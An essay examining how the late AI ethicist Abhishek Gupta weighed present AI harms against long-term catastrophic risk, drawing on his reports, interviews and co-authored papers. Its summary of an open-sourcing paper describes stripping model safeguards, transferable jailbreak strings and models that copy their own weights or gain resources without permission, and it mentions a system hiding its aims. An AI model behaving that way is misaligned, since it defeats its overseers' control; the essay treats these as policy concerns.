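In Volume 6, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) turned to governance, adding chapters on the AI ecosystem, design and governance, and laws. Gupta wrote that governments were scrambling to regulate AI's "relentless march". He recommended another new chapter, "Trends", as a starting point for readers who already knew the field. Its first news item, which he summarised, is *DeepMind AGI paper adds urgency to ethical AI*. The title presents AGI as a reason to work harder on ethics now, rather than as a competing concern.

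Volume 6 no longer had a risk chapter, but its contributors included Robert de Neufville and Andrea Owe, who both studied extreme risks at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The volume also summarises two papers from the institute, one about collective action on AI and the other about the moral consideration of nonhumans.

Gupta's own introductions to Volumes 1 and 2 are about the pandemic, privacy, disinformation and human rights, and his notes to Volumes 4, 5 and 6 mostly guide readers through the chapters. In Volume 5 he welcomes calls for practical guidance "rather than just abstract, theoretical frameworks". He doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI in any of these five texts, but he also doesn't say that risk had become less important, so the loss of the chapter is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

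### Volumes 7 and 8

The institute published no volume between February 2022 and November 2025, when Volume 7 came out with a dedication to Gupta, who had died a year earlier. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), a web page that the institute has kept up to date, describes Volume 7 as "less interested in abstract principles" and more in what implementation looks like. Gupta had asked for much the same in his note to Volume 5. The description focuses on the gap between policy rhetoric and what people experience.

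Volume 8 followed in November 2026, with 62 contributions from 91 people in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Pacific and the Americas. It covers who exercised power over AI during the year, where governance fell short and how communities resisted. The institute doesn't mention existential risk, AGI or alignment in its description of either volume. It presents AI mainly as a matter of who decides and who bears the consequences, though a report about power could include a laboratory's handling of a dangerous model.

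## Where did he place priority between present harms and long-term risk?

Gupta came closest to answering this question in a podcast interview with the Project Management Institute, a professional association, evidently in autumn 2020, since he mentions the recent wildfires that had turned California's sky orange. Joe Cahill, the association's chief operating officer, asked how the Montreal AI Ethics Institute was bringing balance to a debate fixated on robots and lost jobs. Gupta answered that some of the "fantastical claims" about AI might only come true in 35 or 40 years. He said "I'm not one to say that we shouldn't be thinking about" long-term concerns, but that policies are mostly things we want to put into practice today. He objected to "ignoring the short-term realities" in favour of advances that might never happen, and hoped that today's policies would also suit the long-term concerns.

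Gupta put the present first, at least for policy on jobs. Extinction didn't come up, so applying his remark to it directly would be a stretch. But he gave less weight to distant effects because they were far off and uncertain, and he never said they would matter less if they came. His guess of 35 or 40 years was ordinary in 2020, but, as Häggström points out, forecasts had shortened greatly by 2024. Someone who sets a problem aside because it is forty years away has to reconsider it when the estimate falls to five, unless they think the new estimate is wrong.

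It is unclear whether Gupta looked at this question again. Searches found no statement in which he ranks extinction against present harms, and none from him on the open letter of March 2023 or the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. He gave dozens of talks and interviews, so such a statement may exist. No title or description in his own list of publications, which runs to 2022, mentions AGI or extinction.

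### Interviews from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Gupta told Akif that bias in datasets was "one of the biggest issues". His institute was also working on the problem of automated political propaganda, and he thought the best defence was "building more competent citizens" who could judge whether a source was credible. In a 2021 TEDx talk, he similarly argued for giving ordinary people enough knowledge to challenge AI systems. Public education of this kind suits harms that people can notice and complain about.

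Cahill also asked him about the risk of AI that optimises for human wellbeing. Gupta compared it to phone pictures of the orange sky, which came out in the wrong colours. A social network can count someone's messages and likes and treat the total as a measure of happiness, but that number leaves out most of what happiness means. Safety researchers worry about the same gap because it makes specification gaming possible. Gupta was more concerned about what people lose when companies reduce them to numbers, and about the money companies can make by keeping them hooked.

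When Gupta considered the future, he usually focused on the near term. He said accidents could fall enough to save millions of lives once every car drives itself, but might rise first, while people and machines share the road and misread each other. He wanted society to "get ahead of the problems" rather than leave them to the market.

In *Abhishek Gupta on AI Ethics at the HBS Tech Conference (Keynote Summary)*, Wright (2021) reports Gupta's explanation of why companies do so little about the harms of AI. The harms are two steps removed from the people making the decisions, so they seem intangible and get less weight. That explanation would fit the neglect of future catastrophes even better, but Wright doesn't report Gupta applying it to them.

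The host's description of *Abhishek vs Terminator*, a 2022 episode of the podcast Important, Not Important, is mostly about who should regulate the AI already used in insurance, mortgages and police records. The title's allusion to killer robots looks like the host's joke.

Tech Brew's short interview with Gupta, *Coworking* (2023), appeared on 22 June, three weeks after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Asked to describe his job, Gupta said he tamed machines and the people who build them, so that we don't end up in a world where "we serve machines more than they serve us". He then said "More seriously" and described his work on responsible AI. He picked sustainable software as his most compelling project and named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as one of his heroes.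 Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, but Gupta didn't mention it and praised him for his excitement about discovery.

In an interview with RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, Gupta said that some of the hype about ChatGPT was "certainly warranted". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics Brief #125*, from late summer 2023, quotes him on whether AI companies would repeat the mistakes of social media. He thought that society was struggling to govern a technology "even more distributed and deep-impacting" than earlier ones, and that people needed to think ahead about how the problems would change. By then he described AI as a very powerful technology, but in these interviews he still treated it as a problem of governance.

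### Severe risks in his own work

Gupta wrote about at least one kind of global disaster, pandemics. His 2020 paper *The Gray Rhino of Pandemic Preparedness* takes its title from a term for a large, foreseeable danger that people neglect, as opposed to a "black swan", a shock that hardly anyone expects. He considered COVID-19 a gray rhino because researchers had repeatedly warned that pandemics would become more frequent. He wanted countries to build data systems in advance to detect early signs, so that they could respond with more targeted measures than blanket restrictions. This shows that he was willing to put effort into preparing for a catastrophe before it arrived. But loss of control over AI, unlike pandemics, has no historical record, so we can't tell whether he would have considered it a gray rhino or a black swan.

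In the same year, he wrote a report with Lanteigne and Heath on publication norms for research open to misuse. The question had become pressing in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, holding back the full version at first. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, was drafting norms for such cases, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two public consultations with it in May 2020.

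Gupta and his co-authors observe that apparently harmless research has sometimes led to applications with serious consequences for humanity. They make six recommendations, none of which would ban publishing. Researchers should have tools to help them decide whether and how to publish, and a network of peers to consult. Papers should include a statement of their broader impact, with extra pages to make room for it. Researchers should also publish the results they expected, and journals and conferences should overhaul peer review. They also consider the objection that strict norms could hold back innovation or create a "black market" for AI research, where papers circulate without any review.

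Three years later, Gupta co-authored a paper that made a stronger claim. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some models likely to appear in the near future will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, led the work. Gupta is listed last of the 22 authors, and Emily Dardaman, who worked for him at BCG's research institute, is also an author.

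An open release here means that anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Seger and colleagues give several reasons why this is riskier than publishing ordinary software:

- Users can strip out the safeguards. Deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.
- They can train the model further on material of their own choosing, and so restore dangerous abilities that the developer had removed or add new ones.
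- Attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in closed ones. Researchers used two open models to generate strings of characters that make a chatbot obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.
- The developer can't take the model back, or make anyone install a repaired version.

The paper is mainly about extreme risks, which it defines as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Its main examples are help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also mentions models that copy their own weights out of a company's computers or gain money and computing power without permission, which it calls "more speculative". In 2023 the authors thought existing models were arguably still below the threshold for the worst of these risks, but they advised people to assume that the next generation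 might cross it. Instead of open release, they suggested giving access in stages or letting outside researchers and auditors study a model while the developer keeps the weights.

This paper is the best evidence that Gupta took catastrophic risk from advanced AI seriously, although, according to a note in it, being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. He was also due to speak about the paper in a 2024 talk, *Open Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, at a conference for open-source AI developers. He would hardly have offered to present it to that audience if he strongly disagreed with its main argument. Gupta also supported open source, and argued in a 2021 article that free and open-source software should be the future of responsible AI. The two positions are compatible, because an open tool for checking bias carries little of the danger of an open model that can help someone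 make a weapon.

The paper acknowledges that existing models already cause discrimination, invade privacy, strain the environment and depend on poor working conditions for data labelers, and it doesn't rank extreme risks above these harms. It argues only that the decision whether to release a model's weights should depend heavily on the worst thing someone could do with them.

### Weapons and government work

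Gupta's work on military AI falls between present harms and long-term risk, because the systems exist now and the harm can be lethal. He took part in a webinar on the technology of autonomous weapons in November 2020. In February 2021 he published *Introduction to ethics in the use of AI in war*, which he described as a quick tour of the ethical and governance issues. He joined a UNIDIR panel on gender bias in military AI that December, according to his list of talks.

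Bias in a military system can get people killed. Suppose an army trains a system on past reports in which soldiers treated nearly every young man near a battle as a fighter. The system may learn to do the same and mark male civilians as targets, inheriting bias from past human decisions as a hiring model can. So Gupta could work on severe harms with the methods he already used for ordinary ones, without taking a view on superintelligence.

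According to UNIDIR, he was also a technical expert in the AI Safety Institute Consortium at NIST, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists as a partner. The US government launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Membership was so broad that joining is weak evidence of which risks a member feared most.

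The same caution applies to his Responsible AI Bulletin on LinkedIn, which covered research on incident response for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. When a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, a company might respond by restricting access to it or withdrawing it. The topic may have appealed to Gupta because it is close to the failover plans he had recommended for years.

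### The newsletter in 2023

*The AI Ethics Brief* is a fair guide to what his institute chose to cover after the argument about extinction became public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sitemap* (2023) lists the titles of 23 issues, numbers 116 to 138, from roughly the second half of the year. None of these titles mentions extinction, AGI or superintelligence. Several mention bias or fairness, and two mention AI's carbon emissions. Others deal with more dangerous uses, including military AI, automated extremism and the use of language models to write fraudulent emails aimed at particular people.

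Titles name only a few items in each issue, so they are a rough guide. Issue 128, for example, also covered the warnings by heads of AI laboratories, the open release of models and who should attend the UK summit. The institute covered the debate but seldom mentioned it in a title.

Issue 125 has the usual mixture. It answers a reader's question about programmers who rely on AI assistants, criticises a chatbot that imitated the abolitionist Harriet Tubman, and summarises research on guiding AI agents with human feedback. It also features a paper on how AI researchers' arguments over ethics had turned into name-calling, with advice on understanding the other side. One passage mentions "my staff at the BCG Henderson Institute", so Gupta probably wrote at least that part.

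### Who gets to set the priorities

Gupta may have cared more about who chose the priorities than about how they were ranked. In September 2020, he and Victoria Heath complained in the *MIT Technology Review* article "AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes" that too many councils and advisory boards consisted mostly of people based in Europe or the United States. Such groups may mean well, but without members from elsewhere they will write global guidelines that reflect the concerns of a few regions.

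He applied the same test to India, where he grew up. He, Nga Than and Ameen Jauhar criticised a 2021 document on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, for lacking Indian context. He evidently thought that having an Indian author was not enough if the ideas came from elsewhere.

Gupta and Heath were writing about ethics boards, but their argument also applies to AI safety. A board in California might rank a rogue superintelligence first, while one in Nairobi might start with the pay of data labellers or with moderation systems that can't process local languages. But broader representation doesn't always favour present harms. People in countries without a large AI industry would also die in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, and they have almost no say over the laboratories whose models might help someone make one. Gupta and Heath's argument is therefore a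 reason to distrust any ranking drawn up by a narrow group, including one that puts present harms first.

### Should present harms come first?

Other writers have argued more directly about whether present harms or long-term risk should come first, though none was answering Gupta. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that our foremost concern should be preventing the suffering that we know existing and soon-to-exist technology can cause, for example when facial recognition is used to track people and limit their freedom. Researchers have documented these harms and proposed remedies, including the Montreal Declaration that Gupta had taken to his meetups. The essay adds that an AI catastrophe would have to pass through several stages first, and that dealing with concrete problems at each stage would also reduce the larger risk, without making extinction a global priority.

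Fixing concrete problems early works well against some routes to disaster. A company that secures its models against theft today will be better prepared when the models are more dangerous. The approach works less well for a system that hides its aims, like the paperclip maker, because there may be no concrete problem to fix in the earlier stages.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a middle position similar to Gupta's remark of 2020. The organisation, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It objects that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Time spent on the goals a future machine might have leaves less time for questions such as who controls present machines and whether the public has any say.

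By contrast, the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that severe outcomes matter even when they are unlikely. If there were a one in a thousand chance of AI killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million, far more than that of most present harms. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure that probability. If it were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000, and present harms might rank higher. Still, a person would need to be very confident that the chance is tiny before dismissing it.

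Gupta's own advice somewhat supports Price. He wanted software teams to build in protection early because adding it later costs more. If that is right for a medical app, it seems right for a system that could do far more damage.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spent years on the immediate harms of AI and also fears that advanced systems could threaten humanity's existence. In an interview with Obsolete, he calls ethics versus safety a false choice. One person can plainly care about both, but the choice is more real for a regulator with ten inspectors, who must divide their time between tasks such as checking a hiring model and testing a chatbot for knowledge of weapons.

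In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, a source of immediate social harm or a benefit, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group were already more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

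The experiments are good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one risk at a time. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can express concern about every risk, while a parliament has time for only some bills each year. Gupta's complaint in 2020 was about policy, so the experiments don't refute it. Testing it would require checking whether work on bias, privacy and labour received less money or legislative time after extinction became a public issue.
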